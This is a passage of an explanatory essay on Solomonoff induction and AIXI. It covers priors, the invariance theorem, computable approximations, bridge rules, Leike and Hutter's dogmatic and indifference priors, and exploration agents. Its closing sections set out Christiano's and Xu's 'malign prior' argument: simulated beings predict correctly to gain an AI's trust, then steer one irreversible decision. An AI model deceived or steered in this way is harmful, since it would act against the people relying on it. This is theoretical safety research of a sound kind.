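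A single program can still predict a particular sequence better than the mixture does. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a string of zeros, on which the mixture always incurs some loss, while a program that prints zeros incurs none.

Arbital gives an example to show how hard it is to keep the mixture wrong. Suppose someone rigs the machine so that a one-bit program predicts a 1 with 99% confidence every time, while the rule that Ana used to learn about frost, starting from Beta(1, 1), takes 200 bits. The data are half 1s and half 0s. Each 1 roughly doubles the odds in favour of the one-bit program, but each 0 divides them by about 50. The one-bit program loses more than two bits of its advantage per observation on average, so Ana's rule becomes more probable within about 100 observations.

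If h is the true source of the data, dominance also limits the errors in the predicted probabilities. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

Σ expected (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(h), summed over all time steps

The proof first shows that the expected squared error at each step is at most half the expected extra log loss at that step, measured in natural logarithms. By dominance, the expected extra loss summed over all steps is at most K(h) × ln 2. For a 200-bit hypothesis, the expected total squared error is therefore at most 69.3 over the infinite future. An error of 0.1 contributes 0.01 to this total, so the agent should expect at most 6,931 predictions to be off by that much or more. The theorem does not determine when those errors occur, and it requires the true source to be computable.

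### Changing the machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. But any universal machine U can run an emulator of any other machine V. If the emulator takes c bits, then for every string x

K on U ≤ K on V + c

This is the invariance theorem. The constant c depends on the two machines but not on x. The same reasoning shows that using U instead of V adds at most c bits of log loss, however long the sequence gets.

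Legg applies a similar argument to priors that depend on how the possibilities are described, as when splitting "icy" into two kinds of ice raised the prior for a bad road from one half to two thirds. A simple rule for relabelling or regrouping hypotheses is a short program, so it changes their complexities by only a few bits and their weights by a small constant factor. This rules out large effects from simple redescriptions, but it doesn't rule out the change from one half to two thirds, which is also a small constant factor.

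The constant matters. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that if the two machines stay fixed while the sequence grows, the complexity per bit converges to the same value on both. But if the sequence stays fixed and someone then picks the machine, they can make the difference as large as they like. For example, they could choose a machine on which a whole novel has a one-bit program. Two Solomonoff priors may also make different predictions forever on some sequences, and for an agent that acts, a badly chosen machine can do lasting harm.

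### From prediction to action

So far the agent has only watched. In the late 1990s Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's prior to an agent that acts, called AIXI. At each step AIXI chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is now a program that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, given the whole history and the latest action. AIXI weights these programs by their length, as before, to get a mixture ξ. The value of a history at time t is then

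V(history) = max over actions a of Σ ξ(o, r | history, a) × [γₜ r + V(history, a, o, r)]

where the sum runs over every possible observation o and reward r. AIXI takes the action that gives the maximum. The numbers γₜ set how much a reward counts at each time, and they have a finite total so that V stays finite too. In effect, AIXI looks through every possible future, choosing the best action at its own turns and averaging over what might come back at the others.

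The guarantees for AIXI are weaker than those for prediction. Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one, but many agents can satisfy this condition, including bad ones. He also proved that a version of AIXI whose mixture covers a chosen class of environments will eventually perform as well in each of them as an agent that knew the environment from the start, if a single agent can do so in all of them.

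In one of Legg's two examples of what can go wrong, the agent must open one of two unmarked doors. One leads to plenty of reward and the other to none, and the agent can never go back. It may learn which door was right only after its choice has become permanent, whereas a predictor that makes a mistake gets another chance on the next bit.

The other example is a room full of buttons, only one of which gives a reward. With 1,024 buttons, it takes about 10 bits to specify the right one. An agent that doesn't know which one it is would press about 512 wrong buttons on average before finding it. In the prediction setting, a 10-bit hypothesis limits the total squared error to 3.5. With K bits, the number of wrong presses grows in proportion to 2ᴷ, while the bound on total squared error grows in proportion to K. Neither example reveals a flaw specific to AIXI, because any agent that did not already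 know the answer would have the same trouble.

### What a computer can do instead

No computer can calculate M(x). It would have to find every program whose output begins with x, including programs that run for an extremely long time before they print anything, and no general method can distinguish those from programs that will never print. Running more programs for longer would give a rising series of lower bounds on M(x), but the computer could never determine how close the latest bound was. Predictions are even harder to approximate, because a prediction is the ratio of two such numbers, M(x1) / M(x), and its estimates can move up as well as down.

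Replacing M with some cleverer predictor does not solve the problem. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how to construct, for any computable predictor, a sequence that it predicts badly. Each bit is the one the predictor gives the lower probability after seeing the earlier bits, so its loss is at least one bit at every step. Yet a program can compute this sequence by running the predictor and choosing the less likely bit each time, and that program predicts the sequence perfectly.

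Ana's rule for learning about frost fails on a sequence where each bit is the one the rule gives the lower probability, with ties going to 0. The rule starts by giving a 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first bit is 0. It then gives a 1 a probability of 1/3, so the second bit is 1, which brings the probability back to 1/2. Repeating these steps produces 010101…, an easily spotted pattern that Ana's rule will never learn.

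A computable version can therefore only approximate the method, for example by keeping only programs below some length and stopping each after a fixed number of steps. A computer can then run them all, at least in principle. The dominance inequality still holds for every program on the list, but it isn't guaranteed for the others.

Another option is a speed prior, which penalises programs for running time as well as length. If the agent divides each program's weight by the number of steps the program takes to print the data so far, very slow programs contribute so little that a computer can calculate the total to any desired accuracy. But the bound on the extra log loss rises from l(p) to l(p) + log₂(steps). For a program that needs n² steps to print n bits, this adds 2 log₂ n, so the bound keeps growing with the amount of data.

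Arbital argues that speed priors give almost no probability to quantum mechanics. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer needs exponentially many steps to simulate a quantum one. A speed prior would therefore penalize a universe containing a million-qubit quantum computer by around a million bits, as if its laws were that much longer. This is a strong objection to using a speed prior to describe what the world is probably like. It is a weaker objection to the use of one by an agent that could never run such a simulation and has to predict with what it can compute.

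A third approach is to train a predictor, such as a neural network, on the output of random programs until it imitates the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate what happens when the imitation is imperfect. Suppose its average log loss is within η bits of the ideal, with environments drawn from the prior. In a particular environment h, the total squared error can then be of order

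K(h) + η × 2ᴷ⁽ʰ⁾

compared with K(h) for the exact mixture. They prove that errors this large are possible in infinitely many environments.

Mistakes in rare situations hardly affect the average loss. If the mixture gives an opening string a probability of one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, then replacing the next 10,485 predictions after it with fifty-fifty guesses adds at most 0.01 bits to the average loss. But in an environment that always starts with that string and then follows a fixed pattern, all of those predictions will be guesses. Averaged over environments drawn from the prior, the extra error is only of order η. An imitation of the mixture can therefore score very well on typical tests and still fail badly in a rare environment. Li and Teng suggest that this partly explains why language models do well on benchmarks but poorly on unusual tasks.

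*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) proves that efficient sequence prediction would be possible if there were a feasible way to estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, a version of the measure that counts only programs that finish within a time limit. This is a large assumption, and the result doesn't cover patterns that take too long to compute.

### Is the method universal?

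The textbook authors Ming Li and Paul Vitányi write that Solomonoff's proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. Sterkenburg examines two possible meanings of "universal method".

Calling a learning method universal might mean that it eventually predicts well whatever computable process produces the data. The Solomonoff mixture does this, but so does a plain mixture of all computable distributions, which includes no defective distributions (those whose probabilities sum to less than one). This guarantee also assumes that nature is computable, though that assumption may be broad.

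A universal prediction method might instead mean one that does about as well as any other possible method. Because of dominance, the mixture does about as well as every computable predictor, but it is not itself computable, so it isn't a possible method if the possible methods are the computable ones. Admitting defective distributions was meant to avoid this problem, and it does so for the distributions themselves, since M belongs to the enlarged class and dominates everything in it. However, the predictions calculated from M fall outside the corresponding class of predictions, and arguments like Putnam's apply again at every higher level of uncomputability. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method.

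Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. Dominance only requires every hypothesis to have positive weight, and many weightings unrelated to simplicity satisfy that. Positive weight is indeed enough for the agent to eventually learn a hypothesis, but how much it loses in the meantime depends on the hypothesis's weight w, since the limit is log₂(1/w). Arbital adds that any prior over infinitely many programs must favour simplicity in a loose sense. At most 99 programs can have a weight above 1%, so beyond some length every program must have less. But this argument works for any measure of complexity with finitely many programs at each level, so it does not single out program length.

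Supporters reply that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can run it. Arbital compares Solomonoff induction to Claude Shannon's 1950 recipe for perfect chess, which required searching every possible game. A computer didn't beat the world champion until 47 years later, but Shannon had made clear what the computer was supposed to do. The comparison is imperfect because a chess position has one correct value, which a finite search would find, while the Solomonoff probability of the next bit depends on the choice of machine. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to the ideal for some choice of machine and cutoff, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable predictor. The philosopher Sven Neth describes a dilemma for supporters, who say that different machines lead to the same predictions in the long run and that computable approximations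 get around the uncomputability. Two approximations need not converge to the same predictions, so supporters who rely on approximations can't also rely on convergence.

### Programs without named variables

Ana's graphical model has a variable for ice, so she can look up its probability after any observation. A Solomonoff agent given the same record of frost and late arrivals would end up with a weighted collection of programs. One program might store a bit that behaves just like ice, another might spread the same information over several numbers, and a third might not represent ice at all. To get a probability for ice, someone would have to look inside each program and decide what, if anything, counts as ice.

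Even a single program can be interpreted in more than one way, like the die that two agents predicted equally well, one with a hidden bias in its model and one without. Arbital describes the rule that Ana used for frost both as a mere method of prediction and as a model of a world in which a ball stops at a random point on a table and each later ball lands to the left or right of the first.

The approach does have an advantage over graphs, because its prior penalises a hypothesis for the length of its code, not for the number of things the code describes. A program that already contains stars needs hardly any more code to produce a hundred billion of them. The prior would therefore barely penalise the extra stars that critics objected to, citing Occam's razor, when astronomers first suggested that some hazy patches in the sky were distant galaxies. Ana's recursive model of icy mornings similarly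 defines infinitely many variables in a few lines of code.

### Bridge rules

A small part of something can take more bits to describe than the whole. A very short program can print every possible book, but a program that prints one particular book must contain the information in that book. Similarly, specifying an observer in a universe with simple laws can take more bits than specifying the universe. Suppose Ana's van has a camera, and a Solomonoff agent receives its pixels. To predict those pixels, a program that simulates the entire mountain also needs code that locates the camera in the simulation and converts the light falling on it into pixels.

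This further code is a bridge rule, which translates physical states into observations and, for an agent that acts, actions into physical effects. The length of a hypothesis about the outside world is therefore roughly

length of the laws + length of the starting state + length of the bridge rule

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel say that the bridge rule is probably longer than the laws of physics. If so, the usual case for a simplicity prior is somewhat odd. It relies on the expectation that the world follows simple laws, but the prior measures how simple the world is as seen from one particular camera.

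The length of a bridge rule hardly matters for prediction, but it can matter for action. A bridge rule of a thousand bits adds at most a thousand bits to the agent's log loss, and the agent might incur all of that in the first moments of a video feed. Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learning methods often incur a far larger penalty. As in the room full of buttons, an agent that has to guess an n-digit password may need 10ⁿ attempts, even though the password adds only about 3.3 bits per digit to the hypothesis.

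They also argue that the bridge rule distorts what the agent believes. Covering the camera with a towel is a trivial physical event, but it turns every pixel black, which is very easy to describe in terms of pixels. A hypothesis on which the world changes completely once all the pixels go black is therefore only slightly longer than one on which nothing special happens, and the agent cannot rule it out before covering the camera. The
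problem is worse when the exception is shorter. An exception that adds 20 bits gives the hypothesis about a millionth of the ordinary one's prior weight, while one that adds 3 bits gives it an eighth.

A powerful agent in another possible universe could also deliberately manipulate an AI in this one, by simulating the AI's experiences and feeding them to it through a much simpler bridge rule. The AI might then think it more likely that it was in the simulation, and act on whatever the simulator wanted it to believe. This scenario is more speculative than the towel example because it requires the AI to work out a lot about the simulator's motives.

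In Kosoy and Appel's alternative, each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and the results of computations. A mathematical operation determines which computations the physical world is running, and the agent locates itself wherever the world runs the agent's source code. This approach has no bridge rules of the usual kind. So far they have established the basic mathematics but not proved that such an agent would learn faster.

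### Graphs and program length

Graphs and programs can also work together. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, rebuilt the theory of causal graphs with program lengths in place of probabilities. Each node is a string that describes a single object, such as a text or a genome, so the method needs no repeated samples. The information that two strings share is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

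I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

This and the equations below hold up to a constant. If two strings share a lot of information, one influenced the other or both have a common cause. Suppose two people each write down the same 1,000 bits. If the bits look random, the strings share about 1,000 bits of information, and the two people must have communicated or copied from the same source. But if the bits are the binary digits of π, a short program produces them, so the strings share very little information and coincidence is a reasonable explanation.

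The algorithmic Markov condition extends this to any graph without closed circuits:

K(x₁, …, xₙ) = K(x₁ | parents of x₁) + … + K(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The equation conditions each node on the most compressed form of its parents. It has the same structure as the factorisation of a Bayesian network, but it adds description lengths instead of multiplying probabilities. The shortest description of all the nodes consists of the shortest descriptions of how each node comes from its direct causes. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the equation implies the same patterns of independence as the statistical theory.

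The condition also has a weakness that comes from that theory. For two strings, K(x) + K(y | x) equals K(y) + K(x | y) when the conditioning strings are in compressed form, so the equation holds whether x causes y or y causes x. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that Janzing and Schölkopf chose between the two directions by also assuming that the mechanisms in nature contain no information about one another. Under this assumption, describing the cause's distribution separately from the effect's dependence on the cause wastes no bits. In the wrong direction, the two parts usually share information, so describing them separately takes more bits.

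From ice to frost, Ana's model needs the probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. From frost to ice, it needs 0.32 for frost, 0.5 for ice when there is frost, and 1/17 for ice when there isn't. These numbers look messier because each mixes the frequency of ice with the way ice produces frost. With real data Ana would have only rough estimates, and the difference would be hard to see. Janzing and Schölkopf give a clearer case, in which a two-valued variable shifts a bell curve to the left or right. The other variable then has a distribution with two humps, which has a simple explanation only if the two-valued variable is the cause.

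So a preference for short descriptions can distinguish graphs that statistical independence alone cannot, provided the assumption about mechanisms is true. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so any practical test has to replace it with a cruder measure. The modeller also still has to choose the nodes.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI has hypotheses about its environment but none about itself. Its actions come from outside the world it models. This causes problems when the environment contains other agents trying to predict it. AIXI is uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI, and the theorems that assume the true environment is among them no longer apply.

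In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, and gives probabilities for the agent's next action as well as its next observation. The agent starts with a Solomonoff prior over these universes and updates on its own actions in the same way as on its observations.

They build on an earlier agent called Self-AIXI. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning, and compares this to how people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow. Both papers use reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the output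 of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases.

Including itself in its world model changes what the agent can learn from its own choices. Suppose it plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other player's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting gives it more whatever the other player does. Suppose instead that the agent believes there is a probability s that the other player will make the same choice it does. Cooperating then has an expected value of 3s and defecting has an expected value of s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better if s is above 5/7, as it is against an exact copy, where s is 1.

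This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theorists reject it because the agent's choice does not affect what its copy does. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view for agents of this kind. They also prove that a Solomonoff prior always leads the agent to expect some similarity between itself and its environment. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, since the same code can run both agents. The proof does not establish how much similarity the agent should expect, and whether the agent cooperates depends on that amount.

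The theory removes the division between the agent's choices and the world it predicts, but it requires an oracle that no computer could fully implement. It also still requires bridge rules, because its hypotheses concern a string of actions and observations. A program that starts from the laws of physics must therefore find the agent in the universe and translate the agent's physical state into that string.

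## How much the choice of prior matters

Ana and Ben saw the same frost but took different roads because they had different priors. If they had kept gathering evidence about the pass, their beliefs would have moved closer together. How much the choice of prior matters in the long run depends on how much data the agent gets and whether the data bear on the point where the priors disagree, though many Bayesians conclude from this kind of convergence that it hardly matters.

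### Pseudo-counts

In the ten-observation example, the data favoured an arrow from X to Y by about 3.1 to 1. That calculation used a pseudo-count of 1 for every value in every row. With a general pseudo-count a, a row with counts N₁ and N₂ contributes the factor

[a(a + 1)…(a + N₁ − 1)] × [a(a + 1)…(a + N₂ − 1)] / [2a(2a + 1)…(2a + N₁ + N₂ − 1)]

With a set to 0.01, X contributes the same factor to both graphs, so only Y affects the comparison. Without an arrow, Y has one row with counts of 5 and 5. Each bracket in the numerator is 0.01 × 1.01 × 2.01 × 3.01 × 4.01 = 0.245, and the denominator is 7,678, so the factor is about 1/127,900. With an arrow, Y has two rows, each with counts of 4 and 1. Each row contributes 0.0611 × 0.01 / 0.5003, or about 1/819, and their product is about 1/670,300. The odds are therefore 5.2 to 1 against the arrow.

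| Pseudo-count | Odds on dependence | Posterior for dependence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 to 1 for | 0.755 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 to 1 for | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 to 1 against | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 5.2 to 1 against | 0.16 |

A pseudo-count of 0.01 expresses a strong belief that each row nearly always gives the same result, although it looks like a weak assumption. After a single observation in a row, the agent expects the next one to match it with a probability of 1.01/1.02, or 99%. Mixed results within a row are therefore very unlikely under this prior. Y has one mixed row without the arrow and two with it.

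If X and Y had agreed all ten times, neither row would have been mixed, and the small pseudo-count would have had the opposite effect. The odds in favour of the arrow would have been 77 to 1 with a pseudo-count of 1 and about 30,700 to 1 with 0.01. Steck and Jaakkola (2002) analysed the general case in *On the Dirichlet Prior and Bayesian Regularization*. As the prior strength goes to zero, the odds either for or against an arrow grow without limit, depending on how many of the counts are zero. With enough data, the usual result is a graph with few arrows.

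### The best graph for real data

Silander, Kontkanen and Myllymäki (2007), in *On Sensitivity of the MAP Bayesian Network Structure*, used 20 real data sets to measure how the prior affects the most probable graph. They derived all the pseudo-counts from one imaginary sample, as Heckerman and colleagues had recommended, and spread it evenly over every combination of values. They then had to choose only the sample's size, and for each size they found the most probable graph by exact search.

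In a yeast data set with nine variables and 1,484 cases, varying the prior's equivalent sample size from 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to 34,000 produced graphs with every number of arrows from 0 to 36, the maximum. Nobody would choose such extreme sizes, but ordinary ones also changed the graph. In a data set with 32,561 cases, sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 gave graphs with 28, 29, 31 and 33 arrows. Across all whole-number sizes from 1 to 10, only one of the 20 data sets gave the same graph throughout, and some gave eight different graphs.

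Part of this sensitivity comes from reporting a single graph. In a data set on breast cancer, raising the size from 1.00 to 1.02 added an arrow to the reported graph. Including the arrow changed the natural logarithm of the marginal likelihood by −0.09 at size 1.00 and by 0.02 at size 1.02, so the odds shifted from 1.09:1 against the arrow to 1.02:1 in favour. If an agent averaged its predictions over both graphs, they would hardly change. In the ten-observation example, though, the posterior itself fell from 0.755 to 0.16, and averaging over graphs would not hide that drop.

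The agent can also treat the pseudo-count as unknown and average over it. Suppose it thinks 1 and 0.01 are equally likely to be the right pseudo-count in the ten-observation example. Under either graph, a pseudo-count of 1 makes the data more than 2,000 times as probable as 0.01 does, so averaging gives odds of 3.1 to 1 in favour of the arrow, about the same as using 1 alone. Silander and colleagues averaged over pseudo-counts from 1 to 100. In all 20 data sets, this picked the same graph as the single pseudo-count that best predicted the data, which ranged from 2 to 51.

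This is a good remedy when the agent can do the computation. Silander and colleagues considered it impossible in practice for 30 variables or more, and it requires a prior over sizes, which someone also has to choose. Other researchers later proposed scores that seemed less sensitive, and *Hyperparameter sensitivity revisited* (Silander, 2017) tested whether those scores had solved the problem.

### Changing the universal machine

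A Solomonoff agent has no pseudo-counts, but someone has to choose its universal machine. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by a bounded factor, but that factor can be large compared with the evidence from a short run of data. If the new machine makes one program 10 bits longer and leaves a rival program's length unchanged, the odds between them change by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

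After two frosty mornings and one clear one, Ana's toy machine gave frost on the fourth morning a probability of 0.9. Its program for the three-day cycle had a weight of 1/16, and after the three mornings its coin-flip program had a quarter of the cycle program's weight. On a machine where the cycle program is 10 bits longer, that program's weight is only 1/16,384. After the same three mornings, the coin-flip program has 256 times the cycle program's weight, and the probability of frost falls to 0.502. Each further morning that fits the cycle doubles the odds in favour of the cycle program, so Ana would need ten more of them to be as confident in the cycle as she was with the first machine.

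A delay of ten mornings matters much more to an agent that has to decide tomorrow than to one that will make predictions for years. In the ten-observation example, where the evidence favored one hypothesis by 3.1 to 1, a handicap of 10 bits would determine the result whatever the data showed. Offsetting it would take roughly 36 more observations in the same proportions.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth's dilemma is that supporters of Solomonoff induction cannot rely on both long-run convergence and computable approximations. The case for convergence rests on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If two priors agree on which events have probability zero, both give probability one to the event that their predictions about the whole future converge. Any two Solomonoff priors meet this condition, because each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability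 that the other gives it. Two computable approximations may not meet it. For each computable predictor, Putnam's construction finds a computable sequence to which that predictor gives probability zero, and another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability.

Suppose Ana predicts frost with her Beta(1, 1) rule. Ben gives half his prior to the same rule and half to a strict alternation of clear and frosty mornings. If the mornings do alternate, Ben soon becomes almost certain that they always will. Ana has seen the same mornings, but she gives permanent alternation a probability of zero and keeps predicting frost with a probability near one half.

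Supporters of Solomonoff's prior could accept only approximations that agree on what is impossible. This restores convergence, but all the accepted approximations would then rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and Solomonoff's prior was meant to rule out none. Supporters could instead say that the agent's real probabilities are the uncomputable ones, and that an approximation is only a tool for estimating them. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have a prior that it cannot compute.

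A more modest reply is to give up universality. In the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), one commenter prefers a mixture over programs of limited length and running time. This seems the most workable option, but adopting it means accepting Neth's main point, since the limits and the machine are now substantive assumptions about the world. Subjective Bayesians, who regard a prior as a statement of personal belief, never expected a prior to be free of such assumptions.

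### Why acting is worse than predicting

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent that acts sees only the results of the action it took. If Ana starts out nearly certain that the pass is deadly, she will take the valley road every day, and nothing she sees there will correct her belief about the pass.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem, because a bias in its prior can last forever. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own course of action, but it may never learn what other courses would have brought. They construct two priors that show how severe the effects of this bias can be.

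The indifference prior is for an agent that lives for m steps and chooses action 0 or 1 at each step. It uses a machine U′ built from an ordinary machine U. Every program for U′ begins with m extra bits, one per step. U′ runs the rest of the program on U and passes along the agent's actions, but swaps 0 and 1 at every step whose extra bit is 1.

All 2ᵐ patterns of extra bits have the same length, so they have equal weight. Together, they turn any sequence of actions the agent picks into every possible sequence exactly once, so the average over the patterns is the same whichever sequence it picks. For example, suppose that on U action 0 brings a reward with probability 0.9 and action 1 with probability 0.2. On U′ these probabilities are swapped in patterns that carry half of the weight, so each action brings the reward with probability 0.55. Experience doesn't help, because each step has its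 own extra bit. The agent therefore expects the same reward whatever it does, and every policy is optimal.

U′ is a strange machine. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and its designer has to know how long the agent will live. If the agent lives longer than m steps, the proof no longer works.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's other construction, the dogmatic prior, is more troubling because it requires a much smaller distortion. Choose any computable policy π, such as always taking the valley road, and a small number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but pays nothing ever again once the agent departs from it. The new mixture is

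ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

ξ′ still gives positive weight to every environment in ξ, so it counts as a universal prior. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, and no observation can change their relative weights. These stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

Values are scaled from 0 to 1. Following π is worth at least as much as it would be under ξ alone, because ν matches ξ as long as the agent follows π. Departing from π is worth nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) overall, which is less than ε. The agent will therefore follow π as long as it expects π to be worth more than ε.

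On this scale, the valley road is worth 0.4 to Ana. If ε is 0.05, every other choice is worth at most 0.048 to her, so she will stay in the valley for good, even if the pass is always clear and would have been worth 1. Yet each environment keeps at least a fortieth of its old weight, so the same change of prior would add at most 5.3 bits to a predictor's total log loss.

Even when the task is to guess bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random. Such a prior would not work on an agent that cares only about its next reward, since no threat about the future could affect it. The construction works against Bayesian agents in general if someone can reweight their hypotheses freely. Leike and Hutter mention one notable exception, in which the agent can always return to any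 state it has left and looks further ahead as time passes.

### Measuring intelligence

These results also affect a well-known definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter proposed scoring a policy by its expected reward in every computable environment, averaged with the weights of a universal prior:

intelligence of π = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν

AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test and the agent use the same machine. If they use different machines, AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

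The test is just as easy to rig. Once we know which action AIXI takes first, we can build an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. If this environment has a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99. With a suitable universal Turing machine, a policy of doing nothing can score as close to the maximum as we like.

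Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. This isn't enough to defend the theory, because Leike and Hutter show that the same is true of every policy. For any policy and any rival claimed to be better, there is an environment that leads both to a point where they choose differently, then gives the policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0. They conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of universal Turing machine.

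### More exploration, or a better machine

An agent that does badly because it never tests its beliefs could explore more. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, behaves like AIXI until it expects to learn more than a certain threshold, then spends a while only gathering information. The threshold falls towards zero over time. BayesExp's performance, averaged over time, converges to the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine supplied the prior. Thompson sampling has a similar guarantee. It draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again.

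The guarantee offers limited reassurance, because an agent can satisfy it by falling into a trap, where even the best possible behaviour earns very little. BayesExp also takes exploratory actions even when it assigns a very high probability to disaster. In Ana's example, it would correct a false belief that the pass is dangerous by driving onto the ice to find out.

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) tested agents of this kind in small mazes with a hidden dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. Some agents were told everything except the dispenser's location. Others also had to learn where the walls were, how many dispensers there were and how often each gave a reward. The plain Bayesian agent did significantly better with the broader set of hypotheses, because it had more to learn and so explored more. With the narrower set, it stopped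 exploring as soon as it found the dispenser.

Thompson sampling usually did worse than the plain Bayesian agent, despite its better theoretical guarantee. It kept picking a square and waiting there, but it could plan only six steps ahead, so it did nothing useful when the square was farther away. In mazes without randomness, an agent that always acted on the simplest hypothesis its observations had not ruled out beat one that started with equal weights on all hypotheses. But "simplest" meant earliest in a list that started near the agent's square, so the prior helped because it suited the maze. Aslanides and colleagues used mazes of at most 20 by 20 squares and rough approximations to planning, so the rankings may not hold for larger problems.

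The alternative is to find a machine so natural that nobody would object to it. In 2010 Markus Müller considered a random process that moves from one machine to another, and is more likely to make a move if the program for simulating the new machine is short. The process does not settle into stable long-run frequencies, which would have provided a weighting of machines that favoured none in advance.

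A designer could instead require short programs that translate in both directions between the chosen machine and some reference machine. This would exclude the indifference prior for any long-lived agent, because that prior's machine needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs. It would do little to exclude the dogmatic prior, whose machine needs only about five extra bits to run ordinary programs at ε = 0.05. Translating the other way takes little more than a description of the reference machine and the policy, and "always take the valley road" is a short policy. The designer would still have to choose the reference machine.

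### Hypotheses that contain agents

The dogmatic prior arises only if someone chooses a bad universal Turing machine. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that even a well-chosen universal prior gives weight to hypotheses in which simulators would deliberately mislead the agent. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out this argument, which develops the same worry that Kosoy and Appel raised.

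The Solomonoff prior penalises programs for length but not for running time, so a program that simulates a universe incurs little penalty if that universe's laws are simple. The rules of Conway's Game of Life fit into a few bytes in some programming languages. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would take another 8 bytes, and that an instruction to read predictions from some cell of the grid would take another 2. The total is about 16 bytes, though Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable.

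Suppose intelligent beings evolve in such a universe. They could realise that somewhere an agent is using a Solomonoff prior, and that short programs read certain cells of their universe as predictions of what that agent will see. They could take control of those cells, simulate the agent's world, and output correct predictions until the agent gave their hypothesis more weight. Then, just before the agent made a decision they cared about, they could output predictions that would lead it to choose what they wanted.

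The beings' program might even be shorter than an honest one. An honest program has to pick out the observer, which takes a long bridge rule. Xu guesses that it takes at least a megabyte to specify that someone is making an important decision with a particular version of the prior. The beings look for such decisions, so their program needn't specify this. Xu suggests that they gain a factor of a million to a billion by ignoring agents whose machines give the beings little weight, and another factor of a thousand by ignoring unimportant decisions. Together these give them an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. The figures are rough guesses, but the argument only requires them to be about right for one universe.

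A hypothesis loses weight when it predicts falsely, but the beings could predict accurately until the agent faces a single decision it cannot take back. The usual guarantee does not prevent this, because it only limits the agent's total extra loss to about the length of the accurate hypothesis. If that hypothesis is a megabyte long, the limit is eight million bits, which allows many rare and very harmful mistakes. The dogmatic prior depends on the same weakness, because its threatening environment also matches the ordinary one on everything the agent has seen.

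Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because no line of the program contains the cheating. The cheating results from the plans of beings who themselves result from simple laws. Beings in different universes might want different things, but their efforts would not necessarily cancel out, because a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that one simple universe could dominate any particular decision.

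*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a more serious difficulty. The argument depends on a gap between the computing power needed to use such a prior and the computing power needed to understand one well enough to control it. A commenter replied that such gaps are everywhere, since algorithms for the same problem differ enormously in efficiency. That is true of ordinary problems, but beings in a computable universe could never compute the Solomonoff prior. They would have to estimate how an agent unlike anything in their world would respond to them.

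Wyeth used to reject the argument but now partly accepts it. A Solomonoff agent does not expect to be a computer inside the world it predicts. Under its prior, its observations could just as well come from the middle of a star. The agent therefore needs to explain why they come from a camera attached to a decision-maker, and the hypothesis that someone is simulating decision-makers explains this.

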